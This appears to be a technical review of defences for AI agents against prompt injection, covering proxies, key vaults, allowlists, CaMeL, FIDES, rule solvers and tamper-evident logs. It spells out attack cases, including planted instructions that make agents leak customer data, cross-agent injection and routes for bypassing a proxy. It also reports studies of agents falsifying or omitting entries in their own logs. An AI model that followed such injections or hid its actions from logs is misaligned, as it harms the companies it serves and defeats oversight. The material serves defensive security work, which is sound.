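The extra tries can also reveal the attacker. A single alarm is usually false, but several alarms from one source are much stronger evidence of an attack. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least five out of 20 different harmless texts is about one in 730,000. Real errors are often related, since a website about computer security could trigger many false alarms. Even so, five flagged pages from a site that sells office furniture would be worth investigating.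 The proxy should count each text only once, because an agent resends the same text many times.

An alert only helps if someone acts on it, and an attacker who has practised elsewhere may never trigger one. A filter with few false alarms is still a sensible addition for most companies, because it costs little and stops some attacks. How much a company can rely on it depends on what happens when it fails. After a missed injection, an agent that can only read public documentation may just give a bad answer, but one that can make payments or publish code could do very expensive damage. That second kind of agent should have other protection besides a filter that a patient attacker can beat most of the time.

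## Limits on credentials, tools and destinations that need no text recognition

Some protections still work when the filter misses an attack. A proxy can keep keys away from the agent, restrict the tools it calls and the addresses it contacts, or block an action because of where its data came from. These controls don't depend on recognising malicious text, so rewording the attack does not get past them. But an attacker can still use whatever the rules allow, and some of an agent's actions never pass through the proxy.

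### Keeping the key away from the agent

With credential injection, the agent names the service it needs, and a separate program adds the key to the outgoing request. The model never sees the key, so an injected instruction cannot make it repeat the key. Shroud does this for the model provider's key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests Corvic Security Vault, a product that does the same for other web services.

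The customer gives the vault each service's address and key. The agent's code runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and has only an identifier for each service. When the code sends a request to the registered address, the vault adds the key where the code cannot read it.

Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connection to GitHub and one with a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They made 16 probes, and each gave the result they had specified in advance. Code that held no key asked GitHub who was signed in and got a valid answer, so the vault must have added the key. The researchers found no key in the request the code had prepared, in its environment variables, or in 12 places where programs often store credentials. Three echo services, which return whatever they receive, returned no key, and OpenAI's servers rejected a request because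 it had none.

The FRED connection leaked nothing, but it failed because the vault's settings put the key in a header, while FRED reads it from the web address. Someone still has to configure the vault correctly for each service.

All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they describe the study as a small functional test rather than a certification. They did not test what happens when an approved service redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker has taken over an approved service. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys. The study shows that the basic mechanism works in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence that the vault would stop a determined attacker.

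1claw tells Shroud customers to give the agent read access to the provider key's location in the vault so that Shroud can fetch the key. Customers should check whether the agent can use that permission itself, because an attacker could then inject an instruction to read the key directly. The agent also holds its own key to Shroud. A thief could use that key, within the agent's limits on requests and spending, until the customer cancelled it.

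Hiding a key does not limit what the agent can do with it. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats from 1 to 25. The vault reduced the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. An agent that can delete a project through the vault can still do so on an attacker's instructions. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

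### Lists of permitted tools and destinations

An allowlist names what the agent may do, and the proxy blocks everything else. The list can cover tools, the arguments the agent passes to them, models and network destinations. AEGIS's table of providers is a simple example.

Shroud accepts lists of providers, models, tools and internet domains, but leaving the provider, model or tool list empty allows every item of that type. Its domain check is a blocklist by default, which refuses known risky domains such as pastebin.com and allows all others, so an attacker can avoid it by registering a new domain. 1claw's sample settings only warn about a forbidden domain, so a customer who wants a firm limit has to fill in the list and change the action to "block".

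Suppose a coding agent can send web requests and create GitHub issues (reports about a software project), but is allowed to contact only GitHub and a package registry. It reads a help file with a planted line that tells it to send the company's customer list to an outside server. The line is polite and matches only Shroud's category for instructions hidden in data, so it scores 0.3, and the model follows it. In a second version, the line tells the agent to post the list in a public issue so that the project's maintainers can "reproduce the problem".

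| Check | Send the list to an outside server | Post the list in a public issue |
|---|---|---|
| Injection score, with a threshold of 0.7 | 0.3, so the request passes | 0.3, so the request passes |
| Tool | Web request: allowed | Create issue: allowed |
| Destination | Not on the list: blocked | GitHub: allowed |
| Key | None needed | The vault adds the GitHub key |
| Outcome | The list stays private | Anyone can read the list |

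The allowlist stops the first attack however the attacker words it. The second attack uses only steps that the company has approved. The company could allow issues only in private projects, but then an agent that maintains public software could not do its job.

Rules about arguments have the same difficulty. In one banking task in *AutoDojo*, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. If an attacker changes the account number in that file, the agent still makes the kind of payment the user requested. A list of known payees would block this payment, but also the first payment to any new supplier.

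Someone also has to write the rules, and Progent, a research system from 2025, uses a language model to write them for each task. As *CapLite* (2026) describes it, Progent derives a policy from the user's request, checks every tool call against it, and updates it after each successful call. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time with Progent and about half the time without a defence. Progent lowered the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by at most seven percentage points.

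Progent also remained effective when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, the kind of request on which filters did worst. This was partly because its policy for such a request often allowed only read-only tools. That restriction stops the agent from making a payment that an attacker added to someone's to-do list, but it can also stop the agent from making the legitimate payments on the list.

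### CaMeL: planning before reading

For the altered bill, a useful rule would depend on where the account number came from. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks the origin of such values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains this tracking with a task in which the agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him the time of a meeting.

1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
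2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the channel's messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that looks at the call and these records and either allows or refuses it.

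A "delete all files" instruction planted in the channel has no effect, because the privileged model finished the program before any model read the channel. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A policy that allows messages only to trusted addresses would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program against such policies before any tool runs. If it finds a conflict, the privileged model can rewrite the program, perhaps to look Bob up in the company directory.

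*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the program could not respond to something the agent discovered along the way. This seriously limits coding agents, which cannot plan how to fix a failing build before reading the error message.

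The security results came from a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2 per cent succeeded with CaMeL on every agent. Nearly all of the improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 per cent. However, these were fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts would probably do better against the unprotected models.

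The attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration, a lead agent gets a summary of job applicants from a database and tells a second agent to send it to Julie on Slack. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The lead agent's plan does not change, but its message to the second agent includes the summary, which carries the planted instruction. The second agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its plan includes the email.

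Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded after that, but the share of tasks completed on the maintenance test fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. They ran CaMeL without any data policies; with them, it would probably have refused more tasks.

CaMeL's interpreter can also miss that a value depends on untrusted data. For example, a program might set `approved` to "yes" and change it to "no" only if an outside message contains a complaint. If there is no complaint, the interpreter may still record "yes" as trusted, even though the value depended on the message.

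*AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and than defences that only change the prompt.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last. To make this safe, FIDES hides untrusted results from the model and puts two labels on every piece of data.

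The first label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted. The second lists who may read the data. If x and y are two documents, text based on both may go only to people who may read each of them:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann, Ben and Carl may read x, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read y, then only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

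Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague. The mail tool returns the emails, and FIDES stores their untrusted text in a variable, so the planning model sees only the variable's name. The planning model asks a quarantined model for a summary, and FIDES stores the result in a second variable. The planning model then requests a message to the colleague containing that variable. FIDES checks that no untrusted text influenced the decision to send and that the colleague may read the emails, then inserts the summary and sends the message. An instruction planted in an email could spoil the summary but not change the recipient.

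When the next step depends on an email's content, the planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email requests a meeting. The answer is a single bit, too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can allow the planning model to act on it. An attacker could still cause an unwanted meeting by making the answer "yes".

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacked.

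| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Averaged over the four areas, it completes 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without any checks. The loss is smaller with stronger models. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so current ones may do considerably better.

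With policy checks on, no attack truly succeeded, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. This result depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will use. Trusting too many fields lets attacks through, and trusting too few limits what the agent can do. Many of the banking tasks that the agent could no longer complete required it to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids even when the file is genuine.

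### Proving that an action breaks no written rule

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as logical formulas and requires the agent to submit each action in a fixed format. A program called a solver then checks whether the action, the current state and the rules contradict each other. If they do, the system refuses the action.

In their main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day. If o is the total transferred so far and a is the next amount, the rule is

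o + a ≤ 500

An attacker who wants to move 600 might split it into three transfers of 200. The solver allows the first two, which bring the total to 400, but refuses the third because it would bring the total to 600. A second rule stops the agent from raising the limit unless the agent has a high privilege level.

The system made no errors with the five models that produced valid actions, and the solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision. A language model used as a judge was right 43 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on which model ran the agent. Conventional access rules that examined each action separately were right half the time with four of the five models. That comparison favours the solver, because ordinary banking software can also keep a running total. The perfect score is also unsurprising, because the test attacks were attempts to break the rules the solver enforces.

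A second experiment tested a more useful kind of rule. Once an agent has read confidential data, the system marks its session and refuses any later switch to the public internet. Over 12 rounds, an agent tried to get data out, but after it read the confidential file, it could no longer connect to the outside. The rule does not examine the data, so encoding or paraphrasing the data does not help the agent get around it.

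The word "provably" applies only to the written rules. As the researchers acknowledge, the solver proves that an action does not violate those rules, not that it is safe. For example, a transfer of 100 to a thief satisfies the daily limit. The proof also holds only if the formal description matches what the action does and the agent cannot act without going through the check.

### What a proxy would need to know

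An inspecting proxy could apply some of these ideas, since it can read and edit the conversation in both directions. It could replace a tool result with a variable before it reaches the model and restore the text in the next tool call, much as a redacting proxy does with placeholders. Running CaMeL would require the company to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter, because the interpreter calls the tools.

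The proxy would also need facts about each tool that are often missing from the traffic: who could have written its results, whether a call has consequences, and who can see what it sends. Costa and colleagues added code around each tool to supply these facts as labels, with separate labels even for an email's subject and body. If a coding agent runs a command that prints a file, the proxy receives only the command and its output, not a record of whether a colleague or a stranger wrote the file.

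The proxy must also check that the user's request really came from the user. In a team of agents, one agent's message can appear as the "user" message in the next agent's request to the model. A proxy that trusted every "user" message would make the same mistake as the agent that emailed the applicants' details. The proxy also needs its own record of the session, because a compromised agent could relabel a web page as the user's words when it resends the conversation.

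Publishing a fixed rule helps attackers less than publishing the code of a filter in an enclave, which lets them practise evading it. Knowing that an agent may contact only GitHub and a package registry does not help an attacker reach a third address. A vendor can therefore publish such rules and include them in the measurement with little risk, although attackers can learn from the list which permitted services to misuse.

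### Actions that bypass the proxy

Complete mediation means that a system checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Kenney and colleagues trace the principle to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. A proxy on the model connection achieves this for the model if it alone holds the provider's key, because every request that uses the key then has to pass through the proxy.

The agent carries out its other actions itself. The proxy can remove a forbidden call from the model's reply before the agent receives it, which works well for a narrow tool such as "send payment" but badly for one that runs any shell command. If the model requests `python build.py`, the proxy sees a harmless-looking file name, but the script may contact any server. A command can also assemble a forbidden address from encoded pieces, so a domain list is weaker when the proxy applies it to text than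 when a firewall applies it to connections.

An agent with another network route can bypass the proxy. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits the user's network access, files and any credentials in memory. An injected command could upload files directly. It could also change the setting that points the agent to the proxy, substituting an attacker's address and key, so that the agent's later requests would not pass through the proxy.

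### Enforcing rules elsewhere

A company can also enforce rules at the tool, in a sandbox around the agent, or on separate network hardware.

| Where the rule applies | What it controls well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy on the model connection | Models, spending, the provider's key, calls to narrow tools | What a script does when it runs; traffic on other routes |
| The tool or service | The real action and its arguments, whichever route the agent takes | Actions through other tools |
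| Sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | Misuse of a permitted service |
| Separate network processor | Traffic on its route, even if an attacker controls the host's software | Misuse of a permitted service; traffic on other routes |

Limits are usually most precise when the tool itself enforces them. If the GitHub key allows only reading, GitHub will reject a request to create an issue, whether it comes through the proxy, from a script or from a thief's computer. But someone has to set permissions for every service, and many services offer only broad ones.

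A sandbox can make a proxy much harder to bypass. Its firewall can block all outgoing connections except those to the proxy and a few approved services, so changing the agent's settings doesn't open another route. The company still has to trust the machine that runs the sandbox, because an attacker who takes over that machine's operating system can usually switch off the firewall.

Nvidia Sentry, which NVIDIA (2026) described in October, moves enforcement off that machine's main processor. It runs on BlueField-4, a separate network processor on the machine's only path to the model. Sentry inspects the agent's traffic and enforces rules on access to models, tools and data. It also examines the memory in which the agent runs, so it does not have to rely on what the agent reports about its own behaviour. NVIDIA says that these controls work even if an attacker controls the host's software. That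 is stronger protection than a firewall in the same operating system as the agent, but it requires specific data-centre hardware, so it does not help a developer with a laptop.

Sentry protects the company running the machine from its agents, while an enclave protects a customer from whoever runs the proxy. The two can conflict because Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic to inspect it. A client that verifies the enclave, as AEGIS's sidecar does, would detect the interception and refuse to connect. The company would have to let that connection through uninspected, or have Sentry verify the enclave and open its own connection to it. In the second case, Sentry could read every prompt before the enclave received it.

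## Signed receipts and tamper-evident logs

Filters and fixed rules both fail sometimes, and the company then needs a record of what the proxy received, changed and forwarded. The host usually stores that record, even though the enclave exists to guard against the host. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who holds an earlier signed summary detect a change to an old entry. It does not, by itself, show that the proxy logged every request.

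### From a hash chain to a signed tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and eᵢ is the i-th entry. Changing an entry changes its hash and every later one, so anyone who kept the last hash would notice. However, checking one old entry means rehashing everything after it, which is slow in a long log.

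A Merkle tree shortens the check. To build one, the log hashes each entry, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies such a tree for public logs of website certificates.

Suppose a proxy logs the injection scores of four requests, in hundredths: 12, 91, 35 and 40. This example uses a two-digit toy hash to keep the arithmetic short. The hash of an entry x is the last two digits of 7x + 3, and the hash of a pair is the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right. The operator later changes the second score from 91 to 19 to make a suspicious request look harmless.

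| Part of the tree | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 (score 12) | 87 | 87 |
| Entry 2 (score 91, changed to 19) | 40 | 36 |
| Entry 3 (score 35) | 48 | 48 |
| Entry 4 (score 40) | 83 | 83 |
| Entries 1 and 2 | 41 | 13 |
| Entries 3 and 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Root | 98 | 14 |

An auditor who kept the original root, 98, can see that the log has changed. But with this toy hash, the operator could change two entries so that the root is still 98. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output.

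A customer can check the second entry without seeing the others. The log supplies an inclusion proof, here the hashes 87 and 25. The customer hashes the entry to get 40, combines 87 with 40 to get 41, and combines 41 with 25 to get 98. In a log of about a million entries, the proof would contain 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with the older one. When this log had two entries, its root was 41. Someone who kept that root needs only the hash 25 to compute the newer log's root, 98, and confirm that the first two entries haven't changed.

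Anyone can build a tree over false entries, so clients also need to know who produced the root. The proxy can create a signing key inside the enclave and put the key's hash in the attestation. The host then cannot sign the root of a rewritten tree. Signing every entry separately would be slow, so the logger in *Custos* (2020) hashes each event inside an enclave and signs the hashes only when an auditor asks. It handled up to 1,086,956 events per second, while an earlier enclave-based design handled at most 1,266 on the same hardware.

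### Valid logs with missing entries

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a log that passes every check but may be incomplete. An agent's signed hash chain lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the account.

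Zhao also proves that stronger signatures would not reveal actions an agent leaves out of its log. If an agent sends two approved emails and logs both, its signed log is identical to the one it would produce if it also sent an unapproved email and left it out. No test of that log alone can tell the two cases apart.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay* with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to the record aider keeps and made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

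Reading the records carefully did not solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Comparing the records with a separate ledger of messages between the agent and the model, kept by the researchers' sandbox, worked much better. In one test, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

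An inspecting proxy sits in the same position as that ledger, so its log can be used to check the agent's own record. The comparison can also reveal unintentional gaps. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, the unmodified agent SWE-agent saved a record that lacked some of the model's tool calls. It had rejected some replies, such as those with several calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

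The proxy's log has its own weak point, because the host controls the enclave's network connection and disk.

| What the host does | Why every signature is still valid | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a request before it reaches the enclave | The enclave never creates an entry | The client's own list of requests | The client keeps an honest list |
| Cuts off the end of the log | The shorter log matches an older signed root | Client-held receipts or outside witnesses | Someone kept newer evidence and checks it |
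| Restores an old copy after a restart | The old copy was once the real log | A monotonic counter | The host cannot reset the counter |
| Shows readers different versions | Each version has its own signed root | Outside witnesses | Readers rely on some of the same honest witnesses |

### Counters against old copies

A running enclave can keep the latest root in memory. After a restart, it has to load the log from the host's disk, and the host can supply yesterday's copy, whose signatures are still valid. If the enclave continues from that copy, it will sign a second, different version of today's entries.

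A monotonic counter is a number that can only go up. The enclave increments the counter with each entry and writes the new value in the log. If the log ends at 900 after a restart but the counter is at 1,000, the log is an old copy.

According to *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), virtual machines protected by current hardware have no built-in counter, so a trusted party outside the machine has to keep one. Intel's SGX did have counters, but an earlier system that relied on them took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update, and frequent use would wear the counters out within days.

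Each update to an outside counter requires a network round trip, so CVM-Store can cover several entries with one update, at intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds. Entries written since the last update have no protection. At the longest interval, a proxy handling 100 requests a second could lose about 28 entries without the counter showing it. The proxy could prevent this by holding each answer until the next update, which would add a short delay.

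Detecting an old copy does not restore the missing entries. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains that a system that can only detect rollback has to stop, so the attack becomes a denial of service. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes an append-only ledger that runs in enclaves and keeps several replicas so that the service stays available.

### Witnesses against split views

A dishonest host can also start two copies of the same measured proxy and send a customer to one and an auditor to the other. Each copy would keep a valid log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their specification leaves the remedy to other work.

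The usual remedy is a witness, an outside party that signs a log's root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed. The witness can do this from hashes, without reading any prompts. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness can establish that a log only grows, but detecting split views takes several.

Suppose there are 15 witnesses and a client requires signatures from eight. Any two groups of eight must share at least one witness, and an honest shared witness would refuse to sign the second version. If clients required ten signatures, any two groups would share at least five, so the check would still work with up to four dishonest witnesses.

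This calculation assumes that the customer and the auditor choose from the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, points out that if the customer and the auditor trust entirely separate groups of witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing.

The witnesses also need to be independent. The 15 hardware witnesses that transparency.dev describes have separate custodians, but one team at Google operates them all. The same team's page on transparency.dev lists development and staging witnesses, with a production witness still in preparation. A proxy vendor could also ask its largest customers to act as witnesses, since they have an interest in an honest log.

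### Receipts that the client keeps

The enclave can also sign a short receipt for each request and send it to the client with the answer. If the client later asks for an inclusion proof and the log cannot provide one, the receipt is evidence that an entry has disappeared.

Receipts require no outside organisation, but the client has to store and check them. The host can withhold a receipt, so the client should treat an answer without one as unconfirmed. An attacker who controls the agent could also delete its receipts, so the company should store copies on a separate machine.

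### Agreeing on the terms before the request

Receipts are more useful if the client specifies in advance what it will accept. Wang and Tian (2026) built a gateway based on this idea, described in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*. As in AEGIS, the operator's ordinary servers carry only encrypted traffic while an enclave calls the provider, but this enclave also signs a record of each request.

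The client sends a contract with its request:

C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)

R is the set of permitted routes, each specifying a provider, model, account and network address. R₀ contains the routes on which the request may start. F lists the permitted fallbacks and the failures that justify them, k is the maximum number of attempts, and h is the hash of an agreed price list.

The operator signs a policy in the same format, and the enclave does only what both documents allow.

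| | Client's contract | Operator's policy | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |
| Starting routes | A | A, C | A |
| Fallback from A to B | After a timeout | After a timeout or overload | After a timeout |
| Maximum attempts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Price list | Version 7 | Version 7 | Version 7 |

If the price lists differ or no starting route remains, the enclave refuses the request.

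The enclave records each attempt and its result in a route trace. Under the combined rule, the client would accept a trace in which A times out and B answers. It would reject a trace that starts with B, even though B is a permitted route, or one in which the enclave switches to B after A fails in some other way. It would also reject an answer from B's provider and model at the wrong network address.

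When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a closing record that contains the trace, the provider's token counts, the expected charge, and hashes of the contract, the request and the response. The client checks the signature against the attested key and recomputes the hashes and the charge. In one test, Wang and Tian removed a failed first attempt from a trace, and the client rejected the record. These checks would not detect a provider that exaggerated its token counts, because the enclave accepts those counts without verifying them.

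The client can display an answer as it arrives, but Wang and Tian advise waiting for the closing record before taking any irreversible action that depends on the complete result.

Wang and Tian measured their gateway's delay on one computer with a simulated provider. They compared the time within which 95 per cent of requests finish (the 95th percentile) with that of an ordinary gateway. Their gateway took 0.442 milliseconds longer with one request at a time, and 4.215 milliseconds instead of 2.727 with 32 at once. Its peak throughput was 10,650 requests per second, 79 per cent of the ordinary gateway's. The tests ran outside an enclave, so the results do not include the enclave's overhead.

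A separate prototype in an AWS Nitro Enclave completed 30 live requests to GPT-5.5, and the client accepted all 30 closing records. This shows that the signing and checking work with a real provider. Each contract allowed only one route, so the live requests could not test fallback, which ran only against simulated providers.

Wang and Tian state that their protocol does not guarantee a complete log. The operator's servers store the closing records and could delete some. The enclave could make missing records detectable by adding each record to a Merkle tree and having outside witnesses sign the roots.

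### Extending the contract to filter settings

A similar contract could cover the filter settings that someone can change without changing the proxy's measurement. Wang and Tian do not test this extension. The client would specify the highest injection threshold it accepts, whether redaction must be on, and how old the list of secrets may be. The enclave would then use the stricter threshold:

t = min(t_client, t_operator)

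A contract that requires redaction and a threshold of at most 0.7 would therefore still protect a customer if someone had relaxed their account settings. The closing record would include the settings, the version of the secret list and the verdict. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that already records the policy and evidence behind each decision but has no outside witnesses.

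The contract has to come from someone other than the agent. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent accept a threshold of 1, which blocks nothing. The company's security team could sign the contract, and the enclave could refuse any contract without that signature.

Redaction also interferes with one of Wang and Tian's checks. Their client works out what text the enclave should have sent to the provider and compares that text's hash with the one in the record. A client without the list of secrets cannot work out the redacted text. The proxy could solve this by returning the redacted text over the encrypted connection. The client could then confirm its hash and look for passwords the filter missed or code it damaged.

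### Phala's receipts

Phala already issues a signed receipt for each response from its gateway, which routes requests to models running in enclaves. Phala's *Receipt* lists the events a receipt can contain, including receiving the request, choosing a route, checking the provider's enclave, and returning the response. The receipt also contains hashes of the text at several stages. If the request's hash on arrival differs from its hash on forwarding, the gateway changed the request, but the hashes do not show what it changed.

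Phala's *Verify a Response* describes how the client fetches the receipt, checks its signature, and compares its hashes with those of the request sent and the response received. The receipt's statement about the model provider is only an assertion by the gateway, so the client should also check the provider's own attestation evidence. Providers differ in how much their evidence covers.

Many customers may never run these checks, because an ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic library pointed at Phala's address does not perform them. Phala's own proxy for coding agents verifies the gateway first, but it audits receipts after delivering the responses, so the agent may act on a response before its receipt is checked.

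The receipts also do not form a complete log. Their documented fields include no sequence number or link to an earlier receipt, so a customer would have to compare the receipts with its own count of requests to tell whether any are missing. An outside auditor would need the customer's help, because fetching a receipt requires the API key that made the request.

### What to record

A receipt that contains only hashes is of little use to an investigator who does not have the original text. Logging the full text would solve that problem but create a new store of secrets, much like an archive of flagged requests.

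Plain hashes can also reveal information. If someone can predict everything in a request except a four-digit PIN, they can hash all 10,000 versions and find the one that matches. Wang and Tian acknowledge that their public records have this weakness. An observer who knows that a request is one of two candidates can usually tell which one it is from the hash.

The remedy is a salted commitment, which hashes the text together with a long random number. A vendor can do the same for a filter's private weights. Each log entry needs its own random number, because reusing one would show when two requests were identical.

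| What the log contains | What an investigator can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Read everything | A thief can read everything too |
| Plain hash | Confirm a text that someone else kept | Guessing short or predictable text |
| Salted commitment | Confirm a text if someone kept both it and the random number | Losing the text or the number |
| Encrypted text | Read everything with the key | Theft or loss of the key |
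| Redacted text | Read the context around each redaction | Secrets that the filter missed |

A proxy for a typical coding agent could combine these methods. It could record the time, destination, model, settings, score and verdict of every request, with salted commitments to the text before and after redaction, and keep redacted, encrypted copies of flagged requests until a fixed deletion date. If the Merkle tree covers the commitments rather than the text, the company can delete the copies without invalidating the log.

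Zhao recommends deciding which claim the records must support before choosing what to keep. To show that the proxy filtered every request in March at a threshold of 0.7 or lower, an auditor needs the settings and an independent count of requests, but not the prompts. To find out who received a file, the auditor needs the recipient's address. Zhao notes that a draft standard for agent identity leaves such details out of its minimum audit fields.

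Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duties begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others.

### Wrong verdicts and actions outside the proxy

A log records a filter's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. If the filter scores a poisoned help file 0.3 and the proxy forwards it, the entry "0.3, forwarded" is accurate and its signature is valid. IETF's *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft format for such records, similarly states that a valid receipt proves that the holder of the signing key vouched for its contents, but not that the model's output was correct.

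A company could find these mistakes later by running a newer filter over encrypted copies of old requests to see which attacks the old filter missed. It would need to save the text of requests, not just their hashes, and include some that the old filter did not flag, perhaps a small random sample.

The log also records only the traffic that passes through the proxy. When the agent runs a script, the log contains only the command and whatever output the agent sends back, and an attacker who controls the agent can send false output. An auditor who wants to know whether the agent sent customer data elsewhere needs other records, such as firewall or mail gateway logs.

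A claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to support. Zhao gives the example of a claim that a person approved every email. One email without an approval disproves it, provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting it requires independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent contacts supply those records. Each service would sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt it so only the agent's owner could read it, and publish it in a witnessed log. An attacker who controlled the agent could not forge or delete these receipts. However, as Figuera acknowledges, services currently have no reason to issue them, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator could sign a false one. A script that uploads files to an attacker's server would leave no receipt.
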